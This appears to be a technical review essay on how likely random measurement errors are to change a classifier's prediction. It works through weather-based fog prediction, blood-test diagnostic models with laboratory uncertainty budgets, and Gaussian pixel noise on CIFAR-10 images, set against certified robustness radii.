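The correlation between an input's distance from the decision boundary and its robustness depended strongly on the scale of the errors. It ranged roughly from 0.2 to 0.8 for Iris and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Ionosphere, with a peak at an intermediate scale. When errors are tiny, nearly every input has a robustness close to 1, however far it is from the boundary. When errors are very large, an altered input can land almost anywhere, so its starting point hardly matters. As Scher and Trügler note, the classifier determines the scale at which distance best predicts robustness, while the application determines the scale of the real errors, so the two would match only by chance.

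Distance from the boundary keeps growing as an input moves away from it, while robustness levels off at 1, so the correlation between them would be below 1 even if both ranked the inputs identically. Scher and Trügler therefore stress that the two measures did rank some inputs differently. They do not say how much the rankings differed, which a rank correlation would have shown.

Some of the disagreement may also come from inexact distances, because the search methods find a nearby input with a different class but not necessarily the nearest one. Scher and Trügler acknowledge this weakness. A complete verifier could have computed exact distances for a network of this size, at least for some inputs. The corner example shows that some disagreement would remain even with exact distances, but the experiments do not establish how much.

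They also compared independent errors with errors that had randomly chosen correlations. The correlations barely changed the robustness values for Ionosphere but visibly changed them for Iris. However, the Iris plot uses a scale of 100, at which the errors have at least 25 times the variance of the flower measurements, so it gives little information about errors of a realistic size.

### The visibility network

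The error estimates for Graz come from a real dataset, ERA5, which is a reanalysis: a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model. The European weather centre, ECMWF, produces it in one detailed hourly version and an ensemble of ten lower-resolution versions. Scher and Trügler took ten weather variables from the grid point closest to the airport and trained a two-layer neural network to predict whether visibility there was below 10 km. Meteorologists usually call it fog only when visibility is below 1 km, so the network's "fog" class also includes mist, haze and heavy rain.

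They used hourly data for 2022, divided into repeating blocks of two weeks for training, one for validation and one for testing. Neighbouring hours have similar weather, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training data in the test set. They trained the network on the detailed version, which is the best guess of the weather. For each test hour, they calculated a covariance matrix from the ten ensemble members. The assumed error is therefore larger in hours when the members disagree, and it includes correlations between errors in different variables, such as temperature and humidity.

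For many test hours the robustness was close to 1, meaning that the uncertainty in the weather data was very unlikely to change the prediction. It was lower for some hours but never below 0.5, so the prediction was never more likely to change than to stay the same. Scher and Trügler compared these values with distances computed by the attack algorithm DeepFool, and again the two measures differed.

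The lower limit of 0.5 on the probability that a prediction stays the same is less informative than it looks, although the paper finds it interesting and remarks that a good classifier need not have it. If the boundary is straight and the errors are symmetric about zero, an error e and its opposite −e are equally likely, and at most one of them can carry the input across the boundary, so the flip probability cannot exceed 0.5. It can exceed 0.5 only where the boundary bends sharply compared with the size of the errors, as at the input (0.1, 0.1) in the table. The Graz result therefore suggests that the network's boundary is fairly smooth at the scale of the weather errors, and a simple linear classifier would probably give much the same result.

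The hour-by-hour values are more useful because a forecaster could flag the hours with low robustness and check the predictions for those hours against another source. Neither the distance nor the network's average accuracy would identify these hours, because neither accounts for how uncertain the weather data were then.

ERA5 is compiled after the event, so a live forecast would have to use predicted weather as the network's input. Those inputs would have larger errors than ERA5's, which would probably be more likely to change the network's prediction.

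### Ten members for ten variables

A covariance matrix for ten variables contains ten variances and 45 covariances, and ten ensemble members are too few to estimate these 55 numbers well. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter. If a prediction's true flip probability is 6.7%, an error of that size changes the estimate to about 2% or 11%, depending on its direction. Two variables with unrelated errors will often show a correlation of 0.3 or more, positive or negative.

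The matrix also gives an estimated error of exactly zero for at least one combination of the ten variables, because ten points vary around their mean in at most nine independent directions. The real error of that combination is surely not zero, and if it affects the predicted class, the flip probability will be too low.

CEDA, a British archive that distributes ERA5, warns that the published spread is calculated with a divisor of 10 instead of 9, which makes the standard deviation about 5% smaller than the usual sample estimate. The ensemble's lower resolution may also hide errors in local details that affect visibility.

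Running the network directly on the ten members would avoid the need for a covariance matrix. But if all ten gave the same class, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the flip probability is below 26%. Values close to 1, like those in the Graz results, therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution between and beyond the ten members. Scher and Trügler repeated their calculation 20 times, and the results of any two runs correlated above 0.999. This shows that they drew enough samples from the assumed distribution, but it is not evidence that the distribution is right.

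Pooling the ensemble over hours with similar weather would give a steadier covariance estimate, but it would remove some of the hour-to-hour differences that make the method attractive.

### When the assumed errors are wrong

Scher and Trügler stress that modelling the errors takes expert knowledge of the application, and that the errors in use may differ from the ones assumed. For example, if the first sensor also reads half a standard deviation too low at the input (1, 5), the flip probability rises from 0.16 to 0.31. Centring the density away from zero can account for a bias like this if it is known, but usually someone would correct it instead.

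An unknown bias that persists also links successive predictions. For example, input error might have a 10% chance of changing the prediction in each of ten successive hours. If the errors are independent, the chance that no prediction changes is 35%. If a single error lasts all ten hours, that chance can be as high as 90%, but all ten predictions then change in the remaining 10% of cases. The hourly probabilities are 10% in both cases, so they don't show how likely the predictions are to change together.

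Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tried to remove the need for a known distribution. They used a program to search for the random noise that makes a classifier fail most often, within a limit on how much each pixel may change. The table below shows their results for one network on CIFAR-10, converted to average flip probabilities for images the network classifies correctly. The learned noise in the table has the same distribution for every image.

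| Largest change per pixel | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 8.9% | 93.7% |
| 16/255 | 2.7% | 26.8% | 99.95% |

The flip probability is roughly ten times as high with the learned noise as with uniform noise. An assessor who assumes uniform noise for convenience could therefore underestimate it by about that factor, even with the correct limit on the size of the errors. Random noise of either kind is still far less harmful than an attack, which supports Scher and Trügler's view that random noise and attacks need separate measures.

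There is no particular reason to expect a real camera to produce the learned noise, so the middle column is probably too pessimistic for most sensors. It is still not a guaranteed upper limit, because Wang and colleagues searched only mixtures of a few normal distributions, and a wider search could find something worse. They prove that with no restriction on the distribution, the measure becomes identical to worst-case robustness, because all the probability can then be placed on the single most damaging error. The result can therefore differ from an ordinary certificate only if something is known about the sensor.

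### Robust and wrong

A low flip probability, like a certificate, does not mean that the predicted class is correct, as Scher and Trügler make clear. But they do not report their visibility network's accuracy, so it is hard to judge how useful the high robustness values are.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, account for accuracy by comparing each output with the true value. They add normal noise to the inputs, calculate the mean squared error over the whole test set, and repeat this many times. Their score is the level that the error stays below in 95% of the repetitions, so an inaccurate model scores badly even without noise. The score describes a whole dataset, so a forecaster could not use it to decide which hours' predictions to distrust. They also vary the noise over a range of levels instead of measuring it.

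For classifiers, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) proposes a measure based on the probability of a correct prediction in the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen input. This measure also describes the classifier as a whole.

Neither approach replaces the flip probability for a single prediction, but that probability covers only one of several sources of uncertainty. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists measurement uncertainty in both new inputs and training data as contributors to a prediction's uncertainty. The Graz network learned from best-guess weather data that also contained errors, and the flip probability leaves out their effect because it treats the trained network as fixed.

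### Rare flips, many features and proofs

Sampling is least reliable when the flip probability is very small. If it is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 draws will contain no flips, in which case the estimated robustness will be exactly 1. Finding no flips in 10,000 draws shows, with 95% confidence, only that the flip probability is below about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, a network that makes a prediction every hour would have two or three changed predictions a year.

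Special sampling methods can estimate much smaller probabilities. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews fifteen papers on such estimates and credits the earliest to Webb and colleagues, who used multi-level splitting. This technique uses the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next-highest score. The program draws errors, keeps the tenth with the smallest margins, and generates new errors of the same kind near these. It repeats this until the margin reaches zero and the class changes. If that takes six rounds, the probability that an error changes the prediction is about (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, and the program has needed thousands of runs instead of many millions. The method can miss a small region of changed predictions if the margin does not shrink gradually toward it.

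The accuracy of a Monte Carlo estimate depends on the number of draws and the flip probability, regardless of the number of features, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Scher and Trügler, who worry more about the number of features, therefore seem too pessimistic when they argue that sampling must fail with many features because no one could draw enough errors to explore the whole surroundings of an input. Such exploration would be hopeless, but estimating the share of errors that change the prediction does not require it. Many features do make it harder to specify the errors, as the ten variables at Graz already show.

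In a direct follow-up that supports this, *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, Schweimer and Scher (2022) calculate the flip probability exactly for decision trees. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes, each with a single class. The robustness of a prediction is the total probability that the altered input falls into a box with the same class. The "both inputs exceed 0" classifier is a small decision tree, and Φ(a) × Φ(b) is the probability that the altered input falls into its one "yes" box.

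On images of handwritten digits shrunk to between 9 and 100 pixels, the exact values matched estimates from one million random draws to about the third decimal place at every size, which is the accuracy one would expect from that many draws.

The exact method becomes slow as features are added, because each one multiplies the number of boxes. For a forest of five small trees on 25-pixel images, one test image required 19,118 boxes and 488 seconds. Leaving out the boxes outside the region that contains 99% of the error probability reduced this to 296 boxes and 8 seconds. The omission can change the result by at most one percentage point, and in practice the difference was negligible. Schweimer and Scher leave neural networks, whose class boundaries are much more complicated, to future research.

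For networks, Scher and Trügler suggest that verifiers could prove that the flip probability under a given error distribution is below a chosen threshold, instead of proving that no error within a fixed distance changes the prediction. The 0.53 in the corner example is a crude bound of this type. Tighter bounds were possible before their paper. Zhao describes PROVEN, a 2019 method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions and uses them to derive a bound on the flip probability.

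## Blood tests: turning known laboratory error into a test of the model

Medical laboratories have unusually good information about the errors in their data. They measure the same control samples every day to check their analysers, and researchers have published data on how much people's blood values vary over time. The developer of a blood-test model can therefore build an error distribution from many repeated measurements, whereas the Graz study had ten ensemble members.

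*What's in a number* describes two kinds of variation that affect a blood result. Analytical variation is the imprecision of the test itself, which gives slightly different results when one instrument measures the same sample twice in a row. Biological variation is the fluctuation of the measured substance around a person's usual level, or set point. Laboratories state both as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If the two are independent, the total CV is the square root of the sum of their squared CVs.

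Biological variation counts as error if the model should classify the patient's usual state, because a sample shows the patient at only one moment. If the model should classify the blood in the tube, only analytical variation counts.

### COVID-19 detection with simulated variation

In *Everything is Varied* (2022), Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues tested models that detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests. They used data on 1,422 emergency patients in Milan from February to May 2020, 53% of whom had COVID-19. The models received 18 blood values, age and sex. They trained seven common kinds of model, including random forests, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from both classes). They left out neural networks because other models usually do better on this kind of tabular data.

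For each test patient, they drew new blood values from a normal distribution centred on the recorded ones. The standard deviation of each value was

reading × √(analytical CV² + within-person CV²).

They took the analytical CVs and the within-person CVs of healthy people from the literature. They estimated the within-person CVs of COVID-19 patients from repeated tests of 1,104 hospital patients over up to 31 days (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023, journal version).

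| Blood value | Analytical CV | Within-person CV, no COVID-19 | Within-person CV, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 1.9% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| Neutrophils | 3.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Calcium | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) | 3.0% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Aspartate transaminase (AST) | 4.0% | 9.5% | 52% |

They split the patients into three parts, trained each model on two and tested it on the third, with and without simulated variation, and repeated this 100 times. On the recorded values, the best models had an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. With simulated variation, the best AUROC was 0.69 and the best accuracy was 50%, below the 53% that always answering "COVID-19" would have achieved.

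The support vector machine lost the least accuracy, but its drop of 25 percentage points still means that at least a quarter of its predictions changed.

That effect is surprisingly large for this amount of variation. For a patient without COVID-19 and with average readings, the simulated standard deviation is about a fifth of the spread between patients for white-cell count and about a tenth for LDH. A possible reason is that the covariance matrix, as printed, contains the reading times the CV, which is a standard deviation, where a variance belongs. If the program treated this number as a variance, the error in an average calcium reading of 2.20 had a standard deviation of 0.28, not 0.08, and so exceeded the 0.17 spread between patients. The 52% for AST also looks like a misprint for 5.2%, since the related enzyme ALT has 5.1%. It is unclear whether either slip affected the simulation.

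Some of the other CVs are doubtful too. The patients without COVID-19 were in an emergency department, yet the simulation gave them the day-to-day variation of healthy volunteers. Neutrophil levels are also unlikely to have been ten times steadier in hospital patients with a changing illness than in healthy people.

Campagner and colleagues also trained models on 100 noisy copies of each patient's data. Gradient boosting trained this way kept an accuracy of 79% under simulated variation. The blood values therefore still contained enough information to reach that accuracy, so the ordinary models' sensitivity was avoidable. The comparison favours the new models somewhat, because the same formula generated the noise for training and testing. The size of the noise also depended on the diagnosis, so the noise itself could reveal the diagnosis. With a CV of 52%, for example, about 3% of COVID-19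 patients would receive an impossible negative AST value, compared with almost no other patients. A laboratory does not know the diagnosis in advance, so its error distribution must not depend on the diagnosis.

### Counting the same error twice

The recorded blood values already contained analytical and biological variation before the simulation added more. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in a reading and τ is the standard deviation of the true values among patients, the recorded values have a variance of τ² + σ². (If biological variation counts as error, the true value is the patient's set point.) New readings from similar patients would have the same variance, but the simulated readings have a variance of τ² + 2σ². They correspond to a laboratory whose errors are about 41% (a factor of √2) larger than the real ones.

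The 80% accuracy on the recorded values therefore already estimates accuracy under ordinary laboratory error, as long as the hospital keeps using the same instruments and sees similar patients. This hospital should not expect a drop to 50%, even if the simulation's CVs were all correct.

Adding noise makes sense if measurement error will be larger in use than in the test data, but the noise should add only the extra variance. If the CV is 3% in the test data and 5% at the new site, the added noise should have a CV of 4%, because 3² + 4² = 5².

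The same problem affects studies of medical records. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* reports that accuracy fell as researchers added more errors to records from the American *All of Us* database. The researchers treated the original records as a gold standard because the noise level in real clinical data is often impossible to determine. Their results therefore show the effect of adding errors to records that already contained an unknown number of them.

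### The true value behind a reading

A second mistake is to assume that true values scatter around a reading the way readings scatter around a true value. Suppose the true values of a substance are normally distributed among patients with mean 100 and standard deviation τ = 10, and each reading has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ = 5. A patient's reading is 120, and the model's prediction changes below 115.

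True values a little under 120 are more common than values a little over it, so a reading of 120 is more likely to be too high than too low. Given a reading r, the true value has a normal distribution with

mean = 100 + w(r − 100) and variance = wσ², where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here w is 100/125 = 0.8, so the mean is 116 and the standard deviation is 4.5. A second reading has the same mean, but its own error raises its standard deviation to 6.7.

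| Known | Unknown | Mean and standard deviation | Probability of a value below 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value 120 | Reading | 120 and 5 | 16% |
| Reading 120 | True value | 116 and 4.5 | 41% |
| Reading 120 | Second reading | 116 and 6.7 | 44% |

Drawing errors around the reading, as Campagner and colleagues did, would give this patient a 16% chance of a changed prediction. The chance that the true value would give a different prediction is 41%, and the chance that a repeat test would is 44%. For a reading of 110, which is below the threshold but above the average, the same method would instead overstate the risk.

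The correction matters most when the error is large compared with the differences between patients. In the Milan data, w is about 0.8 for calcium, as in the example, but about 0.96 for white blood cells, so the shift in the mean is small. With several blood values, covariance matrices replace the variances. The calculation also needs the distribution of true values in the patient's population, because the same reading means something different in an emergency department than in a screening programme.

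### The uncertainty budget

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard way to describe such errors is an uncertainty budget. It lists every source of error in a measurement, gives each a standard deviation (its "standard uncertainty") and records how the errors are correlated. The main reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), better known by its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM.

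The GUM describes two ways to obtain these standard deviations: Type A evaluation, which uses statistics on repeated readings, and Type B evaluation, which uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or the manufacturer's specifications. For example, if a manufacturer guarantees only that a calibrator is correct to within 1.7%, a laboratory can assume that the error is uniformly distributed between these limits, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7%/√3, or about 1%. The GUM treats the results of both types as standard deviations of probability distributions, so a laboratory can combine them in one calculation.

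Type A evaluations need enough repeats and the right formula. In a made-up example, Campagner and colleagues give a patient's white-cell count twice on each of three days: 6.76 and 6.75, then 8.55 and 7.19, then 5.46 and 5.44. Differences within a day reflect analytical variation, and the remaining differences between days reflect biological variation. They calculate a standard deviation for each pair, dividing the sum of squared deviations by 2 instead of 1, and average the three results to get an analytical standard deviation of 0.23. The usual method, which pools the squared differences, gives 0.56, more than twice as much. Three pairs are too few to make either figure reliable.

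To combine the entries, the GUM multiplies each error by a sensitivity c, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input. The variance of the result is then approximately

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ,

where uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in inputs i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs.

For example, laboratories often estimate LDL cholesterol with the Friedewald formula, which subtracts HDL cholesterol and one fifth of the triglycerides from total cholesterol. Orhan, Deniz and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Formulas*, trained models to make this estimate from the same three inputs, using data from 11,681 adults. In their laboratory, the coefficients of variation (CVs) for one control sample were 2.26% for total cholesterol, 2.46% for HDL and 3.77%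 for triglycerides.

For a patient with readings of 200, 50 and 150 mg/dL, the formula gives an LDL value of 120. With these CVs, the standard uncertainties of the inputs are 4.5, 1.2 and 5.7. If the errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the result is

√(4.5² + 1.2² + (5.7/5)²) = 4.8.

If the errors in total cholesterol and HDL have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 4.2, because the formula subtracts HDL from total cholesterol, which cancels part of the error.

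A machine-learning model has no fixed sensitivities, since its response to one input can depend on all the others. For such cases, a 2008 supplement to the GUM uses Monte Carlo simulation with errors drawn from the uncertainty budget. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) recommends considering this method for nonlinear models, but notes that laboratory medicine has no single framework for calculating uncertainty when machine learning is involved.

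Metrologists usually report the spread of the result. The flip probability is instead how often the result crosses a decision threshold. European guidelines put the patient with an LDL value of 120 in the category from 116 to 189. If the true value is 120 and the standard uncertainty is 4.8, the measured value would fall below 116 about 20% of the time.

The budget also suggests that laboratory error is not the main problem. Orhan and colleagues' best model had a root mean squared error of 20 mg/dL compared with direct measurements. If input errors affect it about as much as they affect the Friedewald formula, they account for only about 6% of its squared error. The 20 mg/dL already includes their effect, because the test data came from the same analyser.

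### Flip probabilities for a cancer test

In *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature* (2025), Pescatore, Milliken and colleagues at Immunovia used measured laboratory errors to estimate flip probabilities for a blood test the company developed for early pancreatic cancer. The test combines measurements of five substances into a score and returns "positive" if the score is above a fixed cutoff. To find the imprecision of four of these measurements, they tested control samples four times a day for 20 days. The fifth substance is measured with a commercial test whose precision was already established.

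The study simulated 1,000 repeat measurements for each of 738 patient samples and recalculated the score each time. The result never changed for 695 samples, or 94%. For 17 samples, or 2.3%, it changed in more than a fifth of the simulations. All the uncertain samples had scores near the cutoff, so a laboratory could identify them and repeat the measurement.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They leave out biological variation, and the simulated measurements scatter around the reading instead of the true value. If a score is one standard deviation above the cutoff, this method gives a flip probability of 16%. If errors are small compared with the differences between patients, a real repeat test would fall below the cutoff about 24% of the time, because both readings contain errors. Even when none of the 1,000 simulations changes the result, the flip probability could still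 be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

A single CV per substance can also be too simple. For the protein ICAM1, the day-to-day CV was 7% at high concentrations but 37% at the lowest measurable one. When Pescatore and colleagues used the larger error to recalculate the scores of the 89 samples with low ICAM1 values, the result changed for only two. The larger error might matter more in a model that relies more heavily on ICAM1.

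A common alternative is to add noise and check whether the AUROC changes. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* reports an AUROC of 0.89 with simulated errors of up to 5%, 10% and 20%. This suggests that the score's average performance is stable under noise, but patients can cross the cutoff in both directions without changing the AUROC much.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, show how large this gap between average and individual results can be. They estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for 100 patients with 59,400 models, which differed in type, training sample, source hospital, definitions of two tumour measurements and treatment of missing values. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points on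 average, although the mean AUROC was above 0.9. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above 10%, the threshold for surgery. This was barely lower than the 12% found with 400 training patients per model.

When only the training sample varied, the disagreement fell from 6% to 1% as the data grew. The rest of the disagreement came from differences in modelling, measurement and hospitals combined, so the study does not show how much was due to measurement. It also did not simulate laboratory error. But if hospitals define a measurement differently, that can change a prediction just as an imprecise instrument can, so an error budget should include those differences.

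### A box for the verifier

The budget can also supply the widths of a box like the one in the fuel study, by allowing every feature to change by up to k standard uncertainties. If the errors in n features are independent and normally distributed, the probability that all of them fall inside the box is

coverage = (2Φ(k) − 1)ⁿ,

where Φ is, as before, the standard normal distribution function.

| Number of features | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
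|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.987 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.994 |

A successful proof shows that the flip probability is at most one minus the coverage, which is about 5% for 20 features and k = 3. With k = 2, the usual choice in laboratory reports, this bound rises to 61%.

A failed proof puts no limit on how often the prediction changes. It may change almost never or 40% of the time. Sampling can distinguish these cases, so it is the natural next step.

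If the errors are jointly normal, correlation cannot reduce the box's coverage (Šidák's inequality), so the formula still gives a valid lower bound. Even if the errors are only individually normal, the probability of leaving the box is at most the sum of the features' individual probabilities, which is 20 × 0.27% = 5.4% for 20 features at k = 3. The shape of each feature's error distribution matters much more than correlation. If only the standard deviations are known, Chebyshev's inequality limits each feature's probability of leaving the box to 1/k², and guaranteeing 95% coverage for 20 features requires k = 20.

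Boxes of the required size can be too large for a useful proof. With k = 3, the white-cell count may change by 6% if the box covers only analytical variation, and by 34% if it also covers the biological variation of healthy people. In the second case, calcium may change by about 10% either way, and a range that wide around the average reading covers roughly four fifths of the patients in the Milan data. The proof fails if the box contains any input that the model puts in the other class, which is likely for many patients when all 18 ranges are wide.

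One improvement is to use a different k for each feature. Suppose a model with 20 features is sensitive to only five of them. With k = 2.6 for these five and k = 4 for the others, the coverage is still 95%, but the box is 13% narrower in the directions where the proof is most likely to fail.

The box should also have the right centre. A box centred on the reading contains the true value with the stated probability on average over all patients, but less often for extreme readings. In the earlier example, a box of two standard deviations around the reading of 120 contains the true value 91% of the time instead of 95%.

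For random laboratory error, sampling usually gives the more useful answer. A successful proof for the five substances in the cancer test at k = 3 would show that the flip probability is at most 1.3%, whereas 1,000 simulations without a flip suggest a limit of 0.3%. As with the fuel sensor, the proof has the advantage that it holds however the errors inside the box are correlated.

### Bias between laboratories

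Laboratories use different instruments, reagents and calibrations, so one may consistently report higher values than another. If a reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5% and a bias of 3%, its root mean squared error is 5.8%. Averaging 25 readings reduces this to 3.2%, but no number of readings brings it below 3%.

A measurement bias that was present during training does little harm as long as it stays the same. Errors arise when the laboratory where the model is used measures differently from the one that produced the training data. Pescatore and colleagues therefore compared their measurements of 16 samples with those of the laboratory that had supplied the model's data, and found average differences of up to 11.2% per substance. They aimed to match the earlier measurements because no validated method existed to determine the true concentrations. They accepted differences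 below 20%, but whether a difference of that size is harmless depends on how much it changes the model's output.

They did test one large bias directly. Some people have antibodies that interfere with the measurement of the protein CTSD, and the largest error this caused in their experiments was 29%. When they raised every sample's CTSD value by 29%, 9 of the 738 results changed, all from negative to positive. Repeating the test would not correct these results, because the antibodies remain in the patient's blood.

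The AUROC can miss bias completely because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but may greatly change the number of patients above a fixed cutoff. *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data* reports this problem in models trained on blood-cell counts from one instrument. On counts from other instruments, the models could still identify people with antibodies to a common virus, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, but their predictions were systematically biased.

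A simulation should draw the bias once for each laboratory and keep it for all its patients, because the average error rate over all laboratories can be far from the rate in a particular one. Suppose a patient's true value is 3% above a cutoff, random errors have a standard deviation of 2%, and biases vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 2%. Over all laboratories, the reading falls below the cutoff 14% of the time. This happens 7% of the time in a laboratory without bias, 31% in one that reads 2% too low, and 0.6% in one that reads 2% too high.

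A simpler way to account for bias is to widen the box. A half-width of b + kσ keeps the coverage at or above the value in the formula for every laboratory whose bias is at most b. With a bias of up to 10% and a random error of 5%, the half-width at k = 3 rises from 15% to 25%.

It is better to remove a known bias by recalibration and keep only the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. Li and Plebani point out that this is easier for some substances than for others. Where a reference method exists, laboratories can trace their results to it. Without one, they can only try to bring their methods into closer agreement, and a model trained on one platform may fail on another even though both report the same substance in the same unit.

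Bias can also appear after installation, for example with a new batch of reagents. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes quality control that tracks running averages of patients' results. A sudden change in the average suggests a shift in the instrument, but a change in the mix of patients can look similar. Newer methods use machine learning to tell the two apart.

### Who should supply the budget

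No single organisation has all the information. The laboratory knows its own imprecision from daily control samples. The manufacturer knows the uncertainty of the calibrators and which substances interfere with the test. Estimates of within-person variation come from studies of volunteers, now collected in databases. The model's developer has to state which instruments measured the training data and how the model handles missing values. In the Milan data, creatine kinase was missing for 56% of patients, and a filled-in value is far more uncertain than a measured one.

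The laboratory that will use the model should combine these parts into an error budget, because the errors depend on its own instruments and samples. A developer who set the budget alone would have an incentive to make it small, since assuming smaller errors makes any model look more robust. Li and Plebani propose a digital file for each model that records every input's measurement method, platform, calibration status and any known imprecision. According to *Toward diagnostically relevant isotope-ratio biomarkers*, a statement of uncertainty should also specify whether it includes biological variation and how it treats correlations.

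Correlations between errors are the information most likely to be missing. One solution is to use measured errors directly. *CODI*, a method for infrared spectra of biological samples, can measure a control sample repeatedly under varying laboratory conditions and calculate how far each measurement is from the average. Adding a complete set of these deviations to a patient's data preserves the correlations and any unusual shape of the distribution. This works only for conditions that occurred during the control measurements.

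The budget's numbers are uncertain too. A day-to-day standard deviation estimated from 20 days, as in the pancreatic cancer study, is typically off by about 16%. Errors of this size greatly affect a box with many features. If the real standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, a box meant to have k = 3 has k = 2.5, and its coverage for 20 features drops from 95% to 78%. If they are 50% larger, coverage drops to 39%.

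Metrologists compensate by increasing k when a standard deviation comes from few readings. With ten readings, for example, the k for 95% coverage of a single normal error is 2.26 instead of 1.96. *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), a guide from the British accreditation body UKAS, has separate appendices on choosing k when one source of error dominates. A Monte Carlo simulation can draw the standard deviations from a range of plausible values before drawing the errors.

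The developer can also multiply all the errors in the budget by 1, 1.5, 2 and so on, until too many predictions change or the proof fails. This gives a tolerance that any laboratory can compare with its own measurement errors. A laboratory whose errors are well below the tolerance does not need to know them precisely.

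## Small images with random pixel noise: why noise falls outside the verified ball

A blood test supplies a few dozen values at most, but even a small photograph has thousands. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives n = 3,072 numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). In a grainy picture, every number is slightly off, and together these errors put the picture much farther from the original than the radius of a usual certificate, although a person would still recognise it at once.

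### The length of random noise

Suppose each value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The squared Euclidean length of the noise is the sum of n squared errors, each of which averages σ², so the typical length is

σ√n.

At σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps out of 255, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54. The length hardly varies, because large and small errors average out over thousands of values. About 95% of noisy copies lie in a thin shell at a distance of 5.40 to 5.68 from the original, and almost none lie much closer.

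Certified Euclidean radii for such images are commonly below 1. A change of length 1 could alter 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁰ chance of being shorter than 1. The proof therefore covers practically none of this noise, and it does not rule out any probability, up to 100%, that the noise will change the predicted class.

A box does no better. It would have to allow every value to change by up to 0.43 to contain the noise 95% of the time, according to the coverage formula used for blood tests. If photographs of a cat and a truck both lack very dark or very bright areas, boxes this wide around them would contain the same uniformly grey picture, so no classifier could pass the proof for both.

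Fainter noise fits inside the ball, but coverage falls from nearly all of the noise to almost none over a small increase in σ. A ball of radius 0.5 contains about 98% of noise with σ = 0.0088 (2.2 brightness steps) but only 0.004% of noise with σ = 0.0095 (2.4 steps). If a good daylight photograph has noise of a step or two, a certificate of that radius covers it. It would not cover the same noise at higher resolution, because noise of a single step in a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical length of 1.5.

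### From error rates in noise to the nearest error

Noise outside the verified ball may still be harmless. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) examined how a classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise relates to the distance from an image to the nearest error, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. At the time, researchers paid less attention to failures on ordinary noisy images than to deliberate attacks.

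If the class boundary is straight, only the part of the noise that points toward it matters. However many values the picture has, this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If noise carries the picture across the boundary with probability μ, then

distance to the boundary = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. Random noise of length 5.54 crosses it once in a hundred draws, while a change of 0.23 in the right direction always does. With three values instead of 3,072, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17. Adding dimensions makes the noise longer but does not increase its reach in any one direction.

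| σ | Brightness steps | Typical length of the noise | Distance to a straight boundary at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 13.9 | 0.58 |

The formula assumes a straight boundary, but the boundaries of neural networks are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested how well it describes them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the nearest error they could. They tested networks trained normally and with noise, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10 they also tested a network trained on attacks. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the formula's prediction. The attack-trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

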